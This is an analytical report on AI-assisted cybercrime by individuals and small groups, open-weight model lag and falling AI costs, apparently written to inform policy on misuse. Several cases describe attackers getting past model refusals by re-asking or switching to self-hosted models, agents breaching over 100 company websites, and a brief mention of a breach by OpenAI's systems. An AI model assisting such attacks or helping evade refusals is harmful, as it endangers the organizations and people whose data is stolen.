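In early 2026, Elon Musk said Moltbook represented "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI would begin to improve beyond human control. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also enthusiastic at first but later called the site a "dumpster fire" and told people not to run the software on their computers. Moltbook is still online, but its effect on the world hasn't resembled Musk's description.

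AI.com attracted attention before it had a usable product. Its founder, Kris Marszalek, bought the web address for $70 million, advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and promised a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skill. When Willison (2026) looked at it that month, visitors could only reserve a name, and he thought the product looked like vaporware, software a company announces but may never deliver. Even great reach, bought with far more money than most small groups have, can't make up for a missing product, at least with customers who want to use it.

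## Harmful projects built with AI by one or a few people

Over about three weeks in September and October 2026, one hacker's AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The AI cost about $5,000, according to *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters investigation republished by NDTV. Security companies and police have described several similar cases since 2025. These cases suggest that AI lets small groups attack many more targets, but the measured harm is still smaller than the worst that individuals have caused without AI.

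Hackers who work for governments don't count as small groups here, even when only a few of them do the hacking, because a state can give them staff, money and protection from arrest.

### How investigators counted the people

A computer break-in rarely reveals how many people were behind it, but AI companies can use what their customers typed as evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it. At least 17 organizations may have been affected in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The report also describes someone in the UK who used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

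Anthropic treats each of these as one person. Its records are good evidence of what Claude did, but they would not show a partner who never used Claude.

Most other counts depend on the attackers' mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, found one attacker's plans, code and victim data on an unprotected server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that this attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect organizations' networks, in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. AWS concluded that the attacker was probably an individual or a small group. There was enough code to suggest a large team, but much of it showed signs of being written by AI, such as comments that only repeated function names.

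In another case, an attacker kept his AI tools on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed and gave the whole working folder to OALABS, a malware research group. The folder contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of break-ins at 14 companies. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the attacker had also asked Claude to tidy up his CV, which included his real name. The CV makes it unusually clear who was giving the instructions.

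The security company Acronis found a misconfigured server with more than 90,000 files from a cyberattack campaign against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that Acronis attributed the campaign to one operator using 12 AI agents. The agents didn't communicate with each other, so the operator passed work between them.

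The hacker who attacked Deere used Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn that criminals were using, so he could watch the agents work. The hacker had given them fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions about how to break in. Fagerland saw one copy of Cairn carry out the work, which is good evidence that AI did nearly everything, but two or three people could have shared that copy.

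Police in Seoul have arrested a self-taught coder and six alleged accomplices who they say used generative AI to hack about 90 organizations and steal 8.2 million records, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. These are still allegations, and the police are looking for more victims.

### Did one person write VoidLink?

VoidLink is malware for secretly controlling Linux computers, especially cloud servers. Researchers at the security company Check Point first thought a team had worked on it for months, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026). Then they found the developer's files in an exposed folder.

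VoidLink's project files included a plan for three teams and 30 weeks of work. But the earliest plan was dated November 27, 2025, and a test record from a week later, December 4, described a working program of more than 88,000 lines. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that an AI model wrote the plan, including the division into teams, and that one person probably directed the project. The researchers also gave the plan to the AI coding tool used for the project and got similar code. This shows that one person could have built VoidLink this way, but it doesn't establish how many people were involved.

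Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found victims from as early as September, two months before the plan. It thinks those attacks used version 1.0 and the files describe version 2.0. If so, the developer spent the week on a new version of an existing program, which is much easier than starting from nothing, as Sumner's conversion of Bun showed. Check Point also found that the developer had given the AI some existing code to start from.

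Talos writes that development "seems to be split into teams", though these could be the teams in the AI-written plan. It thinks the people using VoidLink have been active since 2019, and it can't rule out that they were running authorized security exercises. They didn't seem to use AI in the attacks themselves. VoidLink is therefore evidence that AI helps a capable developer build software faster, but it's uncertain how many developers worked on it.

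### The case record

The first table covers how each project began and how investigators counted the people.

| Case | People, and basis for the count | Time | Money | Existing parts reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign (2025) | One; activity on Claude accounts | About a month | Unknown | Claude Code, existing hacking tools |
| Ransomware seller (2025) | One; activity on Claude and criminal forums | Unknown | Unknown | Claude, known techniques |
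| VoidLink (2025–2026) | Probably one developer, but disputed; leaked files | About a week, perhaps for a second version | Unknown | AI coding tool, earlier code |
| FortiGate break-ins (2026) | One or a few; files on an exposed server | 5½ weeks | Unknown | At least two AI services, free hacking tools |
| Break-ins at 14 companies (2026) | One; AI session logs and a CV | Unknown | Unknown | Claude Code, Codex, someone else's server |
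| Korean extortion group (2025–2026) | Seven suspects; arrests | 13 months | Unknown | Generative AI, public hacking lessons |
| Website break-ins (2026) | One; live view of one copy of Cairn | 3 weeks | About $5,000 for AI | Cairn, DeepSeek, Claude Code |
| Twelve-agent campaign (2026) | One; files on a misconfigured server | Unknown | Unknown | Free security-testing tools, AI models |

The second table covers what happened to other people.

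| Case | Route to targets | Measured effect on outsiders | Response and its delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign | Weak points in systems connected to the internet | At least 17 organizations potentially affected | Accounts banned; delay unclear |
| Ransomware seller | Adverts on criminal forums | None measured | Account banned within about 7 months of the first known advert |
| VoidLink | Stolen passwords and software flaws | Several victims; harm unknown | Public warning about 4 months after the first known attack |
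| FortiGate break-ins | Exposed login pages and weak passwords | More than 600 devices | AWS warned its partners; delay unclear |
| Break-ins at 14 companies | Internet addresses chosen by the attacker | 14 companies breached | A victim found the intruder; delay unclear |
| Korean extortion group | Break-ins, then emails and phone calls | About 90 organizations; 8.2 million records stolen | Investigation after 9 months; alleged ringleader arrested after 13 |
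| Website break-ins | Company websites, mainly online shops | More than 100 companies; data theft unknown | NorForge began watching after about a week; some victims made repairs |
| Twelve-agent campaign | Systems connected to the internet | Medical and personal data stolen; total unknown | Public report in November 2026; delay unknown |

It is hard to say which of these projects meet the definition of a sudden disruption, but on present evidence two are borderline and the other six fall short. A change in the victim's security is not enough on its own, because then every burglary would count. The Korean group comes closest because of the number of organizations and records involved, but it had been operating for 11 months before its alleged ringleader began using AI extensively. The website break-ins could also qualify if the hacker turns out to have stolen a lot of data.

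### New ability, saved time or more targets

AI could help criminals commit crimes they couldn't commit before, work faster, or reach more victims. The ransomware seller is Anthropic's main example of a criminal gaining a new ability. Judging by the requests to Claude, the seller apparently couldn't have written the encryption or fixed faults alone, but people may also ask for help with things they could do themselves. Criminals who can't program could buy ransomware long before they had AI, so in this case AI added a seller to an existing market.

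The attacker who breached 14 companies typed short, vague requests full of mistakes. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS concluded the agent did much of the technical work he seemed unable to do himself. But there is no evidence that he made any money. He got into a machine linked to about $4 million in bitcoin, but couldn't take the bitcoin because the file with the keys was encrypted.

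The FortiGate attacker had similar limits. AI wrote technically accurate plans and commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed security updates, and the attacker usually moved on when a target was well protected. The attacker got in through weak passwords, and AWS found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the FortiGate devices.

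Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on records that many criminals left behind from using AI, and finds that what they got out of it depended largely on their existing skill. One novice had AI build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The Mirai botnet, which predates these AI tools, controlled about 300 times as many devices at its peak.

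Another person in the Talos study knew a lot about sending bulk email but little about programming. He used AI to build a system for testing tens of millions of email addresses, much as the nurse in the weak-link example could build an app for hospitals. The system worked badly. Its messages failed a standard authenticity check throughout the period Talos could see, and Gmail began limiting how many it accepted. Much of the AI's later work was fixing problems it had caused.

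In Korea, AI mainly increased the number of targets. The alleged ringleader had worked in penetration testing, which means attacking an organization's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Police say the operation grew significantly after he began using AI extensively in August 2026. The group still relied on people to phone employees of the hacked organizations and press them to pay, and an accomplice recruited these callers on Telegram. AI could probably make such calls too.

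The website break-ins are better evidence that one person can now do more. In one break-in, the agents found no way into a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and eventually found a subtle flaw in one of those. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years and had assumed that such agents would need some supervision.

The agents' low price may matter even more than their skill. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so 100 would take about 2,300 hours, more than a person works in a year. If a human hacker needed the same time and valued it at $50 an hour, each break-in would cost $1,150, compared with about $50 for the agents. An expert might well be faster, but probably not 23 times as fast. Stealing $500 worth of data from a small shop loses money at $1,150 but is profitable at $50, so AI can create new victims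 even if it doesn't enable any new kind of crime.

### How the harm compares with attacks made without AI

In some of these cases, the known effects were smaller than the number of victims suggests. Deere told Reuters it had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive information. The home appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate website with product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken from the other companies.

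Individuals have done more damage without AI. In December 2024 a 19-year-old American student used stolen login details to take data on about 60 million pupils and 10 million teachers from PowerSchool, whose software manages school records. That is more than eight times as many people as the Korean group stole records on. He demanded about $2.85 million, over ten times the $272,000 the group demanded in total. There is no public sign that he used AI.

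Mirai was also much faster, at first taking over about 600 devices every 11 minutes, while the FortiGate attacker needed more than five weeks to take over a similar number. However, a FortiGate device can give an attacker access to a whole company, so 600 of them may be far more useful than 600 household cameras.

The comparison is also unfair because PowerSchool and Mirai are among the worst attacks by very small groups in about ten years, while criminals have had capable coding agents for less than two years. Comparing typical attacks with and without AI would be fairer, but nobody has counted the attempts that failed or had no known effect. Small groups have done great harm without AI, but the record doesn't show whether AI makes such harm more common.

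Two other cases from 2026 involved more obvious losses. NDTV reported that one or more people used AI agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records, according to the security company Gambit. Gambit also found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organizations. It is unclear how many people were involved in either case, so these may not have been small groups.

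### Apps that make sexual images of real people

These apps, the successors of DeepNude, let someone who can't edit photographs turn a picture of a classmate into a fake nude within minutes. Every use can harm the person in the picture, who did not choose to use the app.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The visit count doesn't show how many images people made or how many victims there were. The operators often hide their identities, so it is hard to tell whether a site belongs to one person or a company with dozens of employees.

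In May 2025, nearly six years after the DeepNude app was released, the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours. The harm to someone whose pictures spread around a school is sudden, but the law changed in response to many apps over several years, so no single small group caused the change.

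### What the reported cases leave out

Five of the eight cases came to light because the attacker left files or tools where others could find them, so more careful criminals are missing from this sample. Check Point's digest likewise says that the most capable users of AI leave far fewer traces. In these cases AI mostly helps unskilled people carry out shallow attacks, but that could be partly because unskilled people get caught more often.

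Investigators can also easily miss AI's role even when they know about the crime. Without the leaked files, Check Point would probably still attribute VoidLink to a team. A stolen database usually looks the same whether a person or an AI agent took it, so some attacks that seem to involve no AI may have relied on it heavily.

Many of the investigators, including Check Point, Cisco, Acronis and NorForge, also sell security products or services, so alarming reports about AI are good for their business. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a report that criminals used Claude is embarrassing but also advertises how powerful Claude is and how closely the company watches for misuse. Police may also like to emphasize AI when they announce the first case of its kind.

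Some of the facts have been checked independently. Reuters identified the victims of the website break-ins through its own examination of the hacker's activity, and several companies confirmed an incident. Two security companies studied VoidLink and disagreed about part of the story. The claim that one person now does what once took a team is much harder to check, because it requires guessing how many people the work would have needed without AI.

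### Attacks on a test network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs tests that measure how well advanced AI models can hack, without waiting for a real crime. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and no earlier model had completed all of them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

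The institute built the network as a test range for practising attacks, so the result doesn't mean that the model could take over three in ten real companies. There was certain to be a way through the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. In a defended network, a security team might notice the fourth step and disconnect the computer, which would prevent the remaining 28.

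A range can also understate the danger, because real attackers can often try many targets. The model had to attack one particular network, while the hacker using Cairn could try more than 1,200 websites and succeed at only about one in 12. The FortiGate attacker also gave up on difficult targets.

An agent can itself carry out each step of a computer attack, so its user doesn't need the practical skill with equipment that the novices in the laboratory trial needed. The institute's test is therefore closer to a real attack than a written biology test is to laboratory work.

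### A team's work, or the same crimes done faster?

AWS and Acronis think AI let one person or a few people do what once took a team. The FortiGate and website break-ins support this, at least in the number of targets, since one person could hardly have worked on 1,200 websites in three weeks by hand.

Much of the evidence also fits the other reading, that criminals are still stealing data and demanding money, only faster, and that defenders can use the same tools. AWS attributes the FortiGate break-ins to exposed login pages, weak passwords and missing second login checks, all of which organizations could have fixed without AI. Police in Seoul used an AI system to examine logs and other evidence, and say it helped them arrest all seven suspects within four months.

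Both readings can be true, and together they imply more victims unless defenders improve at least as fast as attackers. If better defences had halved the success rate of the website break-ins, each success would have cost about $100 instead of $50. The Korean group demanded an average of about $7,200 from each of the 38 organizations it threatened. If one in 20 victims paid that much, each successful break-in would bring in $360 on average, which is still more than the $100 it cost. The real profit would be lower, because someone has to contact the victims and collect the money without being traced.

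One fix can protect many organizations, an advantage for defenders that this calculation leaves out. If a software maker uses AI to find a flaw and sends out a fix, every customer who installs it is safe from that attack, and the attacker's success rate could fall almost to zero. The benefit depends on how quickly customers install the fix. A small business with no technical staff may take months, and during that time an attacker's AI agent can search all day for websites that are still vulnerable.

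AI providers can also defend against attacks by refusing harmful requests, closing accounts and restricting access to their strongest cyber features. They have had mixed success. Anthropic banned the extortionist, but only after the campaign had potentially affected 17 organizations. Claude refused nine requests from the man who broke into 14 companies, but he got around the refusals.

The operator with 12 agents had more trouble because commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks. The operator turned to weaker models on rented computers, where no company could close the operator's account with the model or read what the operator typed. Refusals, account closures and monitoring by AI companies will therefore offer less protection as the models that people can run themselves improve.

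## How soon small groups get new capabilities, and at what price

AI companies' controls protect people only until a similar model is available without those controls. In 2026 that has taken roughly four to seven months, depending on the skill tested. When a small group can afford the same work also depends on how fast prices fall, and estimates range from about 40% a year to thirteenfold a year.

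### Cheaper training has two effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how new capabilities spread from the richest developers to everyone else. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips do more computing per dollar and better methods need less computing. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

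They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where *i* is the money spent on computing, f_h converts the money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. Computing per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition about every nine months. If both rates held together, the cost of a given result would fall by a factor of 2^(12/24 + 12/9) ≈ 3.6 a year.

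Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. More people can reach a given capability (the access effect), and every developer can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a model that can do some dangerous job costs $100 million to train today, and that training costs fall 3.6-fold a year. About 3.6 years from now, a group with $1 million could train an equally capable model. By then, a developer still spending $100 million would get a model that would cost $10 billion to train today.

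The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and have increased their spending faster than others. Their lead shrinks only when better performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly improve on them.

Small groups usually pay to use someone else's model or download one rather than train their own. For a lawful project, anyone with a subscription can often use a new model on the day it goes on sale. For uses that developers forbid, the wait depends mainly on how soon any developer releases a comparable open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are published. After that, everyone else can have the capability for the cost of running the model.

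### Time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on the time between large developers discovering a harmful capability and malicious or careless people getting it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It runs from the first demonstration of a capability until it is widely accessible (*Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution).

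In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports her argument by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and it worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is scarce. Copying a file of model parameters requires no scarce material.

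*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. It sorts measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In the clinic example, the booking company could avoid the harmful use by blocking automated requests before anyone writes an app. It could defend other patients by reserving half of the cancelled appointments for people who telephone. A remedy would be to find early appointments for patients who had already waited too long.

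The buffer is wasted if nobody acts, as the weak passwords behind the FortiGate break-ins show. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the objection that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. As a counterexample, the article describes how Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems.

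A published security fix can help attackers if it reaches users slowly. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test of the newer GLM-5.3. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Months of general warning about AI would help here only if the developers also delivered their fixes faster.

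Earlier cases give a rough idea of who can act within four to seven months. Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw about 15 weeks after its release, and record companies sued Napster six months after its launch. The US federal law on fake nude images came nearly six years after the DeepNude app was released. Governments can't prepare for a capability they don't know about, so Pilz and colleagues want large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find.

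### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, since January. On the index it used, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at about three months.

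Individual scores are much less certain than the average suggests. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released five months later, in April 2026, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests on 70 short tasks, which range in difficulty from novice level, with some technical background, to expert level. On these tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network described in the previous section, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI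 considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

| What the test measured | Published | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
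| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The gap in hacking ability had narrowed by mid-2026 from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying its results to other skills and says they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later results suggest that they hadn't matched it by the autumn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Epoch AI's October figure of 6–7 months is also longer than AISI's result for short tasks, though the tests differ. A lag of half a year can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly.

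Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private test results and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's general figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. But some private testers run open-weight models through outside companies, which may provide degraded versions and so make the gap look larger than it is.

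### The price of tokens and the price of finished work

AI providers usually charge software developers by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline since then. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token, adjusted for how capable the models were, fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Nearly all of the fall came from new models that did more for a similar price, while models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, and prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Other reasonable ways of measuring capability give yearly falls of 29% to 59%.

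Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make a task cheaper. If the price per token halves but a new model writes four times as many tokens while reasoning, each task costs twice as much.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. The estimates were 5.3-fold for science questions, 11.7-fold for mathematics and 4.7-fold for software problems. The software estimate is the most relevant to coding agents, but it rests on only 13 observations, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall a year to a rise of almost 50% a year.

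Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If a given amount of AI work becomes ten times cheaper but setting a new record takes a hundred times more of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. A small group with a fixed budget can therefore do more each year and still fall further behind the richest users.

In more recent work, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls thirteenfold a year. According to Zhu, the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach that level since 2023, taking into account both the choice of model and how long it reasons.

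In November 2026, Zhu withdrew a result on the price per completed task from an earlier version of the paper because the data did not establish it. The new estimates are too uncertain to show whether that price rose or fell. They apply token counts measured in mid-2026 to earlier months, and they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. They therefore neither confirm nor contradict the thirteenfold figure.

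The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models largely by making them write longer answers, so new capabilities would stay expensive to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast, and that little data supports Ord's claim about training.

AISI's hacking tests provide limited evidence on the price of finished work. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The price fell 60% in the first comparison and 98% in the second, so the yearly rate of decline depends heavily on the choice of models.

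The faster estimates are probably more relevant to a small group than Zhu's, because Zhu's main index covers models across the whole market, and a group with little money will look for the cheapest model that can do its particular job.

### When a $100,000 build would cost $1,000

Suppose a build needs $100,000 of AI work in December 2026, somewhat less than Sumner's conversion of Bun. If the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches $1,000 after

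t = ln(100) / ln(r)

years. At a tenfold yearly fall, the build would cost $10,000 in December 2027 and $1,000 in December 2028.

| Yearly fall in price | Years until the build costs $1,000 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu's rate for tokens) | 9.0 | December 2035 |
| Fivefold | 2.9 | October 2029 |
| Tenfold | 2.0 | December 2028 |
| Thirteenfold | 1.8 | September 2028 |

These dates assume that a past rate continues, and Zhu says the token rate doesn't support a forecast. One year of flat prices would delay each date by a year. The dates also account only for the cost of the AI work. If the build also needs $10,000 of an engineer's time, and that cost doesn't fall, the total drops from $110,000 to $11,000, which is a tenfold drop instead of a hundredfold one.

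Price could keep most small groups out of a project this expensive for much longer than the four to seven months an open-weight model takes to catch up. Cheaper AI would then raise the threshold formula's count of people able to build. But the website break-ins described earlier cost about $50 each in AI use, so price is already a minor obstacle to that kind of crime.

### Restrictions that money doesn't remove

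A developer can sell a model to the public and still withhold some of its capabilities, as OpenAI did with the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear in March or April 2027. It could take longer, since Kimi K3 was still far behind earlier American models.

Developers can also check customers' identities before giving them access to such features. This should deter people who fear arrest, but a criminal could use a stolen identity or an accomplice with a clean record. Developers can ban an account for misuse only after they notice it, which was too late for many of the extortionist's targets.

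None of these measures works on a model that people run themselves, like those the operator with 12 agents turned to. Training such a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but users can often undo it, according to AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, The Decoder reports. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly don't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web.

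The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary home computer, so most people who want to run them have to rent machines, and the rental company can close their accounts. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Someone who wants to avoid rental companies may have to wait about a year for a new capability instead of four to seven months. Even then, one card can run only a few agents at a useful speed, which is enough to write a program but probably not to attack 1,200 websites in three weeks.
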